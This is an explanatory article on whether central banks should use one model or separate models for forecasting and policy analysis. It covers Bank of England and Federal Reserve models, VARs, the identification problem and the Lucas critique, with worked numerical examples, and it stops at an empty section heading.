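# One model or two: forecasting and policy analysis at central banks

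## Forecasting, policy analysis and the models used for each

Central banks set a short-term interest rate to keep inflation low and steady, and they use economic models for forecasting and policy analysis. Forecasting means predicting inflation, output and unemployment. Policy analysis means working out how those variables would differ if the bank chose a different interest rate. Economists have long disagreed about whether to use one model for both.

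The survey *Forecasting and Policy Making* (Wieland and Wolters, 2012) traces the distinction between forecasting and policy analysis to the econometrician Henri Theil, who in 1958 set out the steps a policymaker should follow. If a forecast shows employment falling too low next year, the policymaker looks for measures that would raise it and then needs a second prediction, of how well each measure would work. The policymaker needs both predictions before drawing up a plan.

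The Bank of England faced both questions in November 2026. Its Monetary Policy Committee voted 8–1 to raise its interest rate, Bank Rate, by a quarter of a percentage point to 4%. Consumer price inflation was 3.5% in September, against a target of 2%, and the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) forecast that it would rise to about 5% by the middle of 2027, mostly because of higher energy prices. To judge whether 4% was too low or too high, the committee also needed to estimate how far and how soon a higher interest rate would bring inflation down.

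Pesaran and Smith (2024) write in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, "Different questions require different types of model to answer them." They suggest that a policy model might be quite large and a forecasting model quite small. In this usage, a policy model contains the policy instrument and the links through which it affects the economy. A forecasting model only has to predict accurately, so its equations need not describe causes.

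Central banks tend to raise interest rates when inflation is rising, so the two often move up together. A forecaster can use that pattern without knowing its cause, but a policymaker who treated it as cause and effect would wrongly conclude that raising rates pushes inflation up. The pattern may also change when the central bank changes its behaviour, an argument known as the Lucas critique.

Pesaran and Smith point out that it may be hard to tell why a machine learning model makes the predictions it does, and that this is a serious drawback for a central bank, which has to explain its decisions persuasively to the public.

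### Why policy has to look ahead

Central banks need forecasts largely because a change in interest rates takes a year or more to affect prices. Binder and Sekkel (2023), in *Central Bank Forecasting*, quote Axel Weber, a former president of the Bundesbank, who said these lags are why central banks cannot influence current inflation and have to take a medium-term view.

In the studies that the Bank of England compared in November 2026, estimates of the lag between a change in interest rates and its largest effect on inflation ranged from about nine months to four years. Work on recent British data suggests about 12 months, but the Bank's staff are wary of relying too heavily on that figure. The rate changes that researchers use for these estimates have become so small that they are hard to separate from noise, and they often fade within a few quarters. A brief change may never fully reach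 the rates on two-year and five-year mortgages, so a lasting change could take longer to have its full effect.

Even on the shorter estimate, the November 2026 rate rise would have its largest effect on inflation around the end of 2027. If the lag is much longer, that effect could come after the energy shock has faded. The committee therefore needs to know roughly when its decision will affect inflation most, and it needs a forecast of inflation for that time.

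Evidence suggests that policymakers act on forecasts. Wieland and Wolters fitted simple formulas to the Federal Reserve's interest rate between 1988 and 2007. A formula using recent inflation and unemployment accounted for 75% of the variation in the rate, while one using the policymakers' own forecasts of the same two variables accounted for 92%. For the European Central Bank (ECB), where the data covered only 2000 to 2010, the comparison was much less clear.

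### Equations, shocks and impulse responses

An economic model is a set of equations, each relating one variable to others. A Phillips curve, for example, is an equation that links inflation to spare capacity, the amount by which output falls short of what the economy can sustain. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026) used one to estimate that inflation would be about 0.2 percentage points lower each year if there were half a percentage point more spare capacity than the Bank's staff thought, with interest rates held on the path that financial markets expected.

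Two equations are enough to show how a model handles a change in interest rates. They simplify a small model that Wieland and Wolters use for illustration, and the coefficients here are invented:

*inflation next period = inflation now + 0.4 × output gap now + price shock*

*output gap next period = 0.5 × output gap now − 0.5 × (interest rate now − inflation now − 2) + demand shock*

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level, so a negative gap means spare capacity. The 2 in the second equation is the inflation-adjusted interest rate at which policy neither stimulates nor restrains demand. A shock is a movement in a variable that the equations do not explain, such as a jump in prices after a war disrupts oil supplies.

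If inflation starts at 3%, the output gap at zero and the interest rate at 5%, and no shocks occur, nothing changes from one period to the next. In a second run of the model, the interest rate is 6% in period 0 and 5% afterwards.

| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, interest rate at 5% throughout | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Output gap after the one-period rise | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
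| Inflation after the one-period rise | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Difference in inflation | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The bottom row is an impulse response, which is the path of a variable after a shock, measured as the difference from its path without the shock. Inflation does not move until period 2 because the higher rate has to reduce demand first. Since both equations are linear, the effect of a given rate change does not depend on the forecast, and the bottom row would be the same if inflation had started at 1% or at 6%. Much of the case for taking the forecast and the effect of a rate change from different models depends on this property.

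### Policy rules, baselines and judgement

In the example someone simply typed in the path of the interest rate. Most policy models instead contain a policy rule, a formula that sets the rate according to the state of the economy. The best known comes from the economist John Taylor, who proposed it in 1993:

*interest rate = 4 + 1.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap*

With inflation at 3% and an output gap of −1%, the formula gives 4 + 1.5 − 0.5, or 5%. The formula matched the Federal Reserve's policy from 1987 to 1992 very well, though Taylor did not estimate its numbers from the Fed's decisions.

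The policy rule in a model splits monetary policy into a predictable response and a remainder, called a policy shock. In *ECB macroeconometric models for forecasting and policy analysis*, Ciccarelli, Darracq Pariès and Priftis made this split for the ECB's June 2023 projection. They found that most of the effect of policy on growth and consumer prices came from the predictable response. A policy shock also supported the economy in 2022, because the ECB had raised rates by less than the rule prescribed.

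The baseline forecast is the central projection against which staff measure alternatives, and it need not be anyone's best guess. Wieland and Wolters give an example from fiscal policy. In January 2009 the US Congressional Budget Office forecast that output would fall by 2.2% that year and grow by 1.5% in 2010. As usual, it assumed that tax and spending laws would not change, although a large stimulus was already under discussion. Two days later Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, advisers to Barack Obama, estimated that a stimulus plan could raise output by 3.6% above the baseline within two years. Other economists, using different models, estimated that the law Congress eventually passed would have about a sixth of that effect. Even a perfect baseline would not have settled this disagreement, because it was about the effect of the policy.

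Finally, judgement is any change that staff or policymakers make to a model's output because of something they know from outside the model. For instance, a government may have announced a rise in value added tax, and shoppers may bring purchases forward to avoid it. Ciccarelli and colleagues note that a model with purely backward-looking equations will miss this, so staff add the effect by hand. In evidence to a parliamentary committee in September 2023, quoted by Pesaran and Smith, Sir Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee starts from a suite of models and adds some quite large judgements. But "the model keeps us honest", he said, because its equations tie the variables together and nobody can change one at will.

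### Three families of model

Structural models consist of equations meant to describe behaviour that stays the same when policy changes. The main type at central banks is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which economists derive from the decisions of households and firms that plan ahead. Statistical models, also called reduced-form models, summarise past correlations without identifying their causes. A common one is the vector autoregression (VAR), in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. Semi-structural models are large and combine equations from economic theory with equations that staff have fitted to the data.

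According to Ciccarelli and colleagues, the ECB uses semi-structural models as its main tool for projections and DSGE models as its main tool for policy analysis. Statistical models serve as a cross-check on both. Central banks do not assign forecasting to statistical models and policy analysis to structural ones, partly for institutional reasons. An academic can build a model to answer one well-defined question, whereas a central bank expects its models to contribute to many tasks, including filling in every line of the forecast tables.

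### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

All forecasts depend on the information available at the time. A conditional forecast also takes the future path of some variables as given, whereas in an unconditional forecast the model predicts all the variables.

The Bank of England published several conditional forecasts in November 2026. In its central projection, energy prices followed the path implied by futures markets, and inflation at the end of 2027 was 4.0%. In an adverse scenario, the staff assumed that oil would cost on average about 30% more, and gas a little over 50% more, than in the central projection, and that wages and prices would respond more strongly. Inflation at the end of 2027 was then 5.5%. Both forecasts assume the same path for interest rates. Combining them into an unconditional forecast requires a probability for each case. If these were the only two possibilities,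 with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the unconditional forecast would be 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 5.5, or 4.3%.

Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, identifies the conditional nature of central bank forecasts as one of three key themes in the 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting by Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Conditionality makes the forecasts harder to judge, because even a good model will miss if an assumption is wrong. In August 2022, as Pesaran and Smith recount, the Bank foresaw a rise in energy prices but not the government's response, so it predicted too much inflation.

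Extra assumptions do not reliably make a forecast better. Ciccarelli and colleagues report a test of the ECB's main DSGE model with data up to the end of 2022. Eight quarters ahead, the average error for inflation was 0.10 percentage points when the model forecast every variable itself. It was 1.42 points when the forecasters fixed the paths of many variables, including oil prices, foreign demand, bond yields and the exchange rate. For output growth, the average error was smaller with the fixed paths, at −0.09 points compared with −0.59 without them.

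Policy analysis can be done by comparing inflation in conditional forecasts that assume the same energy path but different interest rate paths. The quality of the comparison depends on how well the model captures the effects of interest rates. Central banks differ over which interest rate path to assume in the baseline.

### Measuring accuracy

A forecast that is 3 points too high and then 3 points too low has an average error of zero, so the usual measure of accuracy is instead the root mean squared error (RMSE). This is the square root of the average squared forecast error.

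Suppose that three inflation forecasts miss by −1, 1 and 5 percentage points. The squared errors are 1, 1 and 25, their average is 9, and the RMSE, which is the square root of that average, is 3. If the misses are instead −2, 2 and 3, they still total 7 points ignoring signs, but the squared errors are 4, 4 and 9, and the RMSE is only about 2.4. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Methodology* notes that the RMSE penalises large errors more heavily. By default, the Bank compares each forecast with the figures published three years after the first release, because statisticians keep revising the data.

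Recent forecast errors have been large. In February 2022 the Bank of England forecast inflation of 5.5% for the first quarter of 2023, but Pesaran and Smith report that it was 10.2%. For the ECB's staff projections since March 2021, Ciccarelli and colleagues give an RMSE of 4.36 percentage points for inflation four quarters ahead and 0.97 for output growth. One burst of inflation dominates this short period, so these errors are a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary times.

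Central banks cannot test policy analysis as directly as forecasts, because they never observe what inflation would have been without a given rate rise. They can rank forecasting models by their record, but they have to judge policy models largely by their theory and by how well their impulse responses match estimates from past changes in rates.

### One model, separate models or a fixed link

A central bank could use a single model for both jobs. The forecast and the policy advice would then rest on the same account of the economy, and staff could explain one in terms of the other. But if no single model is good at both, the forecast may be less accurate, or the estimate of policy's effects less credible.

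Another answer is to keep separate models, use each for the task it suits best, and leave policymakers to weigh the results. This is easy to set up but can leave the second model with little influence. In 2018 the Bank of England's Independent Evaluation Office reviewed some non-structural models the Bank had introduced to challenge its main forecast. Pesaran and Smith report that the office found staff routinely showed the results to the Monetary Policy Committee, and some members found them helpful, but the Bank had not integrated the models into the forecast process.

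The remaining option is to keep separate models and combine their results by a fixed procedure. In the simplest version, staff take the baseline from the forecasting model and add the impulse response from the policy model. If a statistical model predicts inflation of 3.4% two periods from now, and the policy model shows that a rate rise today would lower inflation by 0.2 percentage points at that horizon, the forecast with the rate rise is 3.2%. The sum is valid only if the statistical forecast does not already allow for the rise.

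## What large policy models and small forecasting models contain

The Federal Reserve has used FRB/US, a large semi-structural model of the US economy, since 1996. The February 2024 version has 284 equations and 365 variables (Luciani 2024, *The U.S. Federal Reserve quarterly model in R*). Only 64 of the variables receive random shocks in simulations. Many of the other equations just add up components or define one variable in terms of others.

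### FRB/US block by block

In the spending block, some households spend all their income each quarter and the rest plan ahead. Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014) explain in *The FRB/US Model* that the planners base their spending on their wealth and the income they expect over their lifetimes. Because future wages are uncertain, these households discount them heavily, and many in effect look only about five years ahead. Firms decide how much capital they want by comparing its cost with the output they expect to sell.

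Households and firms adjust slowly, because changing plans is costly. In simplified form, the equation for most kinds of private spending is:

*change in spending = a × (target − actual spending last quarter) + b × last quarter's change + expected future changes in the target*

The target comes from theory, and the staff estimate *a* and *b* from the data. If *a* is 0.1 and spending is 2% below its target, the first term adds 0.2 percentage points to growth that quarter.

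The equations for prices and wages are Phillips curves, in which inflation depends on spare capacity, the inflation people expect, and the relative prices of food, energy and imports.

The financial block turns the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve controls, into the rates that households and firms pay:

*long-term interest rate = average expected federal funds rate over the life of the loan + risk premium*

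The yield on a ten-year bond rises by only about 0.1 percentage points if investors expect a 1-point rise in short-term interest rates to last one year, and by about 0.5 points if they expect it to last five. Share prices and the dollar respond to long-term rates. Reifschneider, Tetlow and Williams, in *Aggregate Disturbances, Monetary Policy, and the Macroeconomy*, report that in the 1999 version of the model, a 1-point rise in inflation-adjusted bond yields lowered share prices by about 20%, other things equal.

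A policy rule sets the federal funds rate, subject to a floor near zero, and users can change its coefficients.

Expectations enter almost every block of FRB/US, and users choose how people in the model form them. People can forecast with a small VAR that always includes the federal funds rate, inflation and the output gap, or they can have model-consistent expectations, which means they forecast as if they knew the whole model. Users can also mix the two, for example by giving investors model-consistent expectations while households use the VAR.

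The model is too large for the staff to estimate all its equations together. They calibrate some long-run parameters, such as the shares of national income that go to labour and capital, by setting them in advance from other evidence. They estimate the main behavioural equations separately, using small VARs to stand in for expectations. They then assemble the model and check that its behaviour roughly matches the data.

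### How a rate rise reaches inflation in FRB/US

Reifschneider and colleagues simulated a cut of 1 percentage point in the federal funds rate, sustained for two years. The table reverses the signs of their results as a rough guide to the effects of a rise.

| Difference from baseline | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year bond yield (percentage points) | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Share prices (%) | −8.8 | −12.7 |
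| Value of the dollar (%) | +2.2 | +4.9 |
| Output (%) | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| Unemployment rate (percentage points) | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Inflation (percentage points) | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Bond yields move little at first because investors expect the rate increase to be brief. As it persists, borrowing becomes more expensive, shareholders lose wealth, and a stronger dollar makes exports more expensive abroad. House building falls sharply and accounts for about a quarter of the lost output after two years, though it makes up only 4% of spending. Unemployment then rises, which holds down wages and prices, and the stronger dollar makes imports cheaper.

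Expectations account for nearly half of the two-year change in inflation, partly because people in the simulation gradually conclude that the Federal Reserve has changed its long-run inflation goal. Inflation should change less if a central bank keeps its goal and the public knows it.

In 2014, Brayton and colleagues ran a different experiment, in which the interest rate rises by 1 percentage point and the increase fades over time. Inflation fell by at most 0.08 percentage points with VAR expectations and 0.02 with model-consistent ones. The gap arises mainly because people who forecast with the VAR expect the higher rate to last longer, so long-term rates rise further. Both effects are small, partly because the staff had estimated the price and wage equations on data since the mid-1980s, when inflation was low and stable. The estimated effect of policy in a single model can therefore differ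 by a factor of four depending on how people are assumed to form expectations.

### COMPASS and its energy sector

COMPASS is the Bank of England's DSGE model. *Decompositions, forecasts and scenarios from an estimated DSGE model* (Albuquerque, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with an energy sector, which the staff added to analyse shocks like the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

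About 83% of households in the model plan ahead, and the other 17% spend all their income. For the planners, theory gives an equation of this form:

*consumption now = a × expected consumption next quarter + b × consumption last quarter − c × (interest rate − expected inflation) + shocks*

In FRB/US, the staff estimate many such coefficients freely. In COMPASS, *a*, *b* and *c* all depend on a few underlying parameters, such as the strength of households' habits, so changing one parameter alters several coefficients.

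Firms combine labour with capital, then add imported goods, and then imported energy. Energy makes up 5% of household consumption and 3.5% of the inputs to final output. Neither households nor firms can easily replace it. If its relative price rises by 10%, households reduce their use of energy relative to other goods by about 2%, and firms by about 4%. An energy shock therefore raises consumer prices directly and also raises firms' costs.

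Prices follow a Phillips curve:

*inflation now = a × expected inflation next quarter + b × inflation last quarter + c × firms' costs relative to their prices + shocks*

When Bank Rate rises unexpectedly in COMPASS, households that plan ahead postpone consumption and invest less. The pound strengthens, which hurts exports and gradually lowers import prices. Firms need less labour, so wages grow more slowly and the other households have less to spend. Lower costs feed into prices slowly because only some firms choose a new price freely in any quarter. House building does not respond to interest rates in COMPASS, which places it in "other investment", although this channel matters a great deal in FRB/US.

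The policy rule moves Bank Rate 9% of the way each quarter towards the level implied by inflation and the output gap. If inflation rises 1 percentage point above target, Bank Rate goes up by about 0.14 points in the first quarter and eventually by a total of 1.5 points if the excess persists. The rule counts only about a quarter of energy's contribution to inflation, because British interest rates have little influence on world energy prices.

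Theory determines the form of these equations but only some of the numbers in them. The staff calibrate the energy shares and the ease of substitution using studies of households and industries. They estimate most of the parameters that govern how fast prices, wages and investment adjust, starting from a plausible range for each and revising it with 19 quarterly data series from 1987 to 2023. Before estimating, they remove separate trends for the years before and after the 2008 financial crisis, because average GDP growth fell from 0.56% a quarter to 0.38%. Otherwise the model would need a long series of bad shocks to explain ordinary growth after the crisis.

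Albuquerque and colleagues checked COMPASS's results against a VAR. A rise in Bank Rate had a similar average effect on consumer prices in both models, but the effect on GDP lasted longer in the VAR. The staff had chosen the slow adjustment of Bank Rate in COMPASS's policy rule with the response to a rate shock in mind, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Households and firms in COMPASS also react too strongly to announced future rate changes, which is a known weakness of the model.

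For energy shocks, COMPASS matches a regression on past oil shocks well on inflation but poorly on output. A shock that raises inflation by about 4 percentage points lowers GDP by about 1% in COMPASS, while the regression implies a fall of more than 5% after six quarters.

### Autoregressions and VARs

An autoregression predicts a variable from its own past. With invented coefficients, one for inflation might be:

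*inflation next quarter = 0.6 + 0.7 × inflation now + shock*

If inflation is 4% now, the forecasts for the next three quarters are 3.4%, 3.0% and 2.7%. Later forecasts settle at 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 2%, which will be close to average inflation in the data used to estimate the equation. The equation does not include interest rates, so it cannot show what a rate rise would do.

A VAR extends the idea to several variables. With two variables and one lag, it has two equations:

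*inflation next quarter = c₁ + a₁₁ × inflation now + a₁₂ × interest rate now + shock*

*interest rate next quarter = c₂ + a₂₁ × inflation now + a₂₂ × interest rate now + shock*

For any number of variables and *p* lags, economists write:

*yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + A₂yₜ₋₂ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + eₜ*

Here *yₜ* is the list of all the variables in quarter *t*, *c* is a list of constants, each *A* is a table of coefficients and *eₜ* is a list of shocks.

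The number of coefficients in a VAR grows quickly as variables are added. *A structural VAR model for the UK economy* (Brignone and Piffer, 2025) presents a Bank of England model with eight global and UK variables. If a VAR of that size has four lags, each equation has 8 × 4 = 32 coefficients on past values plus a constant, so the eight equations have 8 × 33 = 264 coefficients in total.

Quarterly data from 1987 to 2023 give 148 observations of each variable, and the first four serve only as lags. That leaves 144 observations to estimate the 33 coefficients in each equation, or fewer than five per coefficient. Many of the estimates will reflect accidents of the period. Such a model can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, a problem called overfitting. A model with 20 variables would have 1,620 coefficients across all its equations, estimated from the same 148 quarters.

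### How a Bayesian VAR shrinks coefficients

A Bayesian VAR has the same equations, but the forecaster starts with prior values for the coefficients and adjusts them using the data. The widely used Minnesota prior sets the coefficient on a variable's own most recent value to 1 and all others to 0, so the forecaster starts by assuming that each variable stays where it is. For variables that do not drift, such as growth rates, forecasters often use 0 throughout. They also hold the coefficients on older data more tightly to 0.

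For a single coefficient considered alone, the calculation is:

*estimate = w × value that best fits the data + (1 − w) × prior value*

*w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + variance of the data-based estimate)*

Suppose the best-fitting value is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.20, and the prior value is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then *w* is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, and the estimate shrinks to 0.06. If more informative data reduced the standard error to 0.05, *w* would be 0.8 and the estimate 0.24. All 264 coefficients stay in the model, but those with little support in the data hardly affect the forecast.

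Shrinkage makes forecasts steadier but does not identify cause and effect. To estimate the effect of a particular shock, economists need further assumptions that separate it from the others. Brignone and Piffer make such assumptions for a set of global and domestic shocks, which is why they call their model structural. A VAR can therefore also serve as a small policy model, though it shows far less than FRB/US about the channels through which a shock works.

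### A nowcasting regression

Official GDP figures for a quarter appear in Britain about 40 days after the quarter ends. Before then, forecasters estimate growth from monthly data and surveys, which is known as nowcasting. Moreira (2025), in *Nowcasting GDP at the Bank of England*, starts with a regression of quarterly growth on monthly growth:

*quarterly growth = b₀ + b₁ × growth in the latest month + b₂ × growth a month earlier + … + shock*

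The expected weights follow from arithmetic. If GDP grows by 1% in the second month of a quarter, its level is higher in two of the three months, so quarterly growth is about two-thirds of a percentage point higher. The same reasoning gives weights of 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3 for the five months from the second month of the previous quarter to the last month of the current one. Moreira estimates the weights without imposing this pattern, and the estimates approach it as the monthly figures arrive.

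Business surveys come out sooner but have a looser link to GDP. Moreira runs separate regressions for nine survey indicators, and for the monthly ones forces the weights on successive months to follow a smooth curve. The reason is the same as for shrinkage: with fewer free numbers, there is less risk of fitting noise. Surveys that have recently been more accurate then get more weight in a combined survey estimate. The last step is:

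*nowcast = φ × survey estimate + (1 − φ) × estimate from monthly GDP*

Moreira re-estimates *φ*, the weight on the survey estimate, as data arrive. For the last quarter of 2024 it was about 0.5 60 days before publication and about 0.1 30 days before. If the surveys pointed to growth of 0.4% and monthly GDP to 0.1%, the nowcast would fall from 0.25% to 0.13% between those dates even if neither estimate changed. Staff still make adjustments by hand, for instance when a one-off event distorts a month's figures.

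### What the two kinds cost and what they can answer

Large models need constant work. *Real-time Model Uncertainty in the United States* (Tetlow and Ironside, 2005) studied 30 versions of FRB/US archived between July 1996 and November 2003, about one every three months. Laforte's *Overview of the changes to the FRB/US model (2018)* explains that the Federal Reserve's staff later cut the model from more than 500 variables to about 370 to reduce the work of running it. Among other things, they removed energy from the production equation, because energy prices had rarely changed the model's estimate of annual growth in potential output by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and keeping them would have required a more detailed treatment of US oil production. The Bank of England made the opposite choice after 2022.

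A large model is also hard to explain. The Federal Reserve built a smaller model for the recession scenarios in its bank stress tests. According to its *macroeconomic model guide*, simulations with large models depend on many assumptions that have little to do with the purpose of the tests.

| | Large policy models | Small forecasting models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of variables | 365 in FRB/US; COMPASS is smaller, with 19 data series | One in an autoregression, eight in the Bank of England's VAR |
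| Source of restrictions | Economic theory, accounting identities and outside evidence | Few lags, shrinkage or smooth weights |
| Expectations | Explicit, based on a small VAR or on the model itself | Only as reflected in past correlations |
| Long-run levels | Theory and staff choices, such as a 2.25% interest rate in COMPASS | Usually averages of past data |
| Upkeep | Specialist staff revise equations, data and documentation | Mostly routine re-estimation, with some choice of variables |
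| Questions they can answer | What would a different interest rate do, and through which channels? | What is likely to happen next? With added assumptions, a VAR can also estimate the effect of a shock |

### Pagan's curve

In 2003 the econometrician Adrian Pagan reviewed the Bank of England's models and drew a curve that has framed much of the later discussion. One axis measures theoretical coherence, how well an agreed view of the economy can explain the model's results. The other measures empirical coherence, how well the model fits the economy's history. Among the best available models, those with more of one have less of the other. Pagan placed five types of model on the curve, from the most theoretical to the one that fits the data most closely.

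| Type of model | Long-run path | Adjustment towards it |
|---|---|---|
| DSGE | Derived from optimising behaviour | Also derived from theory, with fully specified shocks |
| Incomplete DSGE | Derived from optimising behaviour | Mostly theory, with some rules of thumb and simpler shocks |
| Type II hybrid | Explicit, and derived from optimising behaviour | Estimated from the data |
| Type I hybrid | Implied by loose relationships, such as a steady ratio of consumption to wealth | Estimated from the data |
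| VAR | No theory imposed | Estimated from the data |

Pagan thought the curve had moved outwards, largely because faster computers could solve more realistic theoretical models. He judged that Type I hybrids had fallen inside it, because Type II models could fit the data just as well and had clearer theory. FRB/US resembles a Type II hybrid because it combines theoretical targets with estimated adjustment.

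The curve is less useful for choosing a forecasting model because it measures fit to past data. An unrestricted VAR with 264 coefficients will fit its sample more closely than a Bayesian VAR with the same variables, but forecasters use the Bayesian VAR, which shrinks the coefficients, because they expect it to predict better.

The economist Simon Wren-Lewis, who had a small role in building two of the Bank of England's earlier models, defended models in the middle of the curve between theory and data in the 2013 Mainly Macro post *Data, Theory and Central Bank Models*. He expected objections from two groups. "Idealists" believe there should be no trade-off, because theory and data go together in any normal science. "Purists" accept DSGE models and VARs but nothing in between, because they think a model either follows from theory or does not. Wren-Lewis suspected that most macroeconomists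 under 40 were purists.

Purists have a reasonable objection to using hybrid models for policy analysis, since the Lucas critique applies to the estimated adjustment in them. But the DSGE models that central banks use also assume some behaviour instead of deriving it from a plan. In COMPASS, for example, 17% of households are assumed to spend all their income.

Wren-Lewis's main example is consumption. In the 1950s Milton Friedman suggested that people spend about a third of a temporary gain in income, but economists later dismissed the figure because he had not derived it formally. Later evidence supports a figure close to his, and work by Christopher Carroll suggests that people who expect to face limits on borrowing in old age might sensibly behave that way. A central bank that had waited for theory to catch up with the data would have used a worse consumption equation for decades, though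 an idealist could reply that theory did eventually catch up. FRB/US already gives many households a planning horizon close to the five years that Friedman favoured, whereas in COMPASS households as a whole spend only about 17% of a temporary gain.

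## Why a model that forecasts well can give wrong policy advice

A model can forecast inflation perfectly and still be wrong about whether a higher interest rate will push inflation up or down. An invented economy with two equations shows how this can happen:

*inflation gap next year = s − 0.5 × r*

*r = 1.5 × s*

The inflation gap is inflation minus the bank's target. The rate gap, *r*, is the interest rate minus the level that neither stimulates nor restrains demand. The letter *s* stands for price pressure that the bank observes, such as rising energy costs. The first equation describes the economy. If price pressure is unchanged, raising the rate by 1 point lowers next year's inflation by 0.5 points. The second equation is the policy rule, which the bank has always followed exactly.

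Suppose a forecaster has records of inflation and interest rates but not of price pressure. Since *r* has always been 1.5 times *s*, *s* has always been 0.667 times *r*, and the first equation becomes:

*inflation gap next year = 0.667 × r − 0.5 × r = 0.167 × r*

A regression of inflation on the previous year's rate gap gives a coefficient of +0.167 and forecasts without error. The coefficient is positive because the bank raises rates when price pressure is high, but only enough to offset three-quarters of it. High rates therefore come before above-target inflation, even though they lower inflation.

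### Setting a different rate

If price pressure is 2, the rule gives a rate gap of 3. The committee asks what would happen if it chose 4 instead.

| Rate gap, with price pressure at 2 | Inflation gap predicted by the regression | True inflation gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0 |

The extra point would bring inflation exactly to target, but a committee that trusted the regression would expect it to push inflation further from target. It might even cut the rate gap to 0, where the regression predicts an inflation gap of 0 but the true gap would be 2.

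Data on price pressure would not solve the problem. As long as the bank follows its rule exactly, all of these equations fit the past perfectly:

| Equation for next year's inflation gap | Prediction for *s* = 2, *r* = 3 | Prediction for *s* = 2, *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| *s* − 0.5*r* | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25*s* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.167*r* | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| −0.5*s* + 0.5*r* | 0.5 | 1 |

Economists call this an identification problem. Several accounts of cause and effect fit the same data, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. The econometrician has to add information from elsewhere or find occasions when the bank departed from its rule. If the bank had once chosen 4 when price pressure was 2, inflation would have been on target instead of 0.5 points above it, and the econometrician could have worked out the true effect from that.

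Such departures help only if the econometrician can tell them apart from the bank's usual response. Suppose price pressure has a standard deviation of 1 and the bank's random departures have a standard deviation of 0.5. A regression that leaves out price pressure will still give a coefficient of +0.1.

A similar mistake appeared in many of the VARs that came into use in the 1980s. They showed inflation rising after an unexpected increase in interest rates, a result known as the price puzzle. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, connect it to the difficulty of separating the effect of interest rates on inflation from the central bank's response to inflation. They point out that a policymaker who believed that higher rates raise inflation would respond to inflation in the wrong direction and make it last longer.

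The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained the problem in 1944 by comparing the economy to a car. Tests on a flat, dry road might show a very accurate relationship between the position of the accelerator and the car's top speed. A driver could use this relationship to hold a chosen speed, but it would not explain how the engine works, and it could break down as soon as any part of the car changed. Haavelmo said that such a relationship has little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relationships hold too. The coefficient of 0.167 has little autonomy because it combines the behaviour of the economy with that of the bank.

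### Different decisions need different knowledge

A central bank can make some decisions without knowing the whole structure of the economy. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits the economist Jacob Marschak with the clearest early statement, published in 1953, of what policymakers need to know. If a government has tried a policy before and other conditions have not changed, past results are enough to predict the policy's effects. Predicting the effects of a new policy usually requires some knowledge of causes, and how much depends on the decision.

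Marschak's main example was a tax on a good that the government had never taxed, so there were no past results to consult. But a tax raises the price buyers pay, and buyers respond to that price. An econometrician who has used earlier price changes to estimate supply and demand separately can therefore work out the tax's effect. Heckman stresses that this works only because the tax resembles price changes that have already happened. If a government introduced a randomly changing tax in an economy that had never known such uncertainty, even good estimates of supply and demand might not help.

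The same reasoning applies to the invented economy:

| What the bank wants to do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|
| Forecast inflation while it keeps its rule | The regression coefficient, 0.167 |
| Predict the effect of raising the rate 1 point above the rule | The effect of the rate, −0.5 |
| Find the rule that keeps inflation on target | The ratio of the two effects in the first equation, 1 ÷ 0.5, which gives *r* = 2*s* |
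| Forecast inflation under any other rule | Both effects, 1 for price pressure and −0.5 for the rate |

A bank that followed the rule in the third row would always hit its target. Interest rates would move a lot and inflation would not move at all, so a regression would find no connection between them. An observer might conclude that interest rates do not affect inflation, when they would be holding it steady.

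### Changing the rule

Now suppose the bank responds less strongly and adopts the rule *r* = 0.5*s*. With price pressure at 2, it sets a rate gap of 1. The old regression predicts an inflation gap of 0.17, but the true gap is 2 − 0.5, or 1.5. The prediction is too low because a rate gap of 1 now indicates stronger price pressure than it did under the old rule. If the forecaster reruns the regression on data from the new rule, the coefficient will be 1.5.

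This is a simple case of the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that economists could not rely on the large forecasting models of the time to compare policies, because the relationships in them would shift when policy changed. He did not dispute that the models forecast well. Forecasters often re-estimated their equations and corrected them for recent errors, which kept the forecasts close to the data even if the underlying relationships were drifting. So a good record of forecasting a few quarters ahead was no evidence that the same equations could predict the effects of a permanent change in policy.

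In the invented economy, anyone who knew the first equation would have predicted the 1.5 correctly. Lucas worried that equations like this one could change too. People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a new rule can change their behaviour.

Suppose half of the −0.5 effect comes from this year's interest rate and half from people's belief that the rate will stay there next year. If the bank starts to reverse every rate rise after one year, and people know this, the second half disappears. A rate gap of 4 with price pressure at 2 then leaves inflation 1 point above target instead of on target. An econometrician who used the −0.5 would wrongly predict inflation on target, even if they had estimated it perfectly from past departures.

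### What rational expectations add

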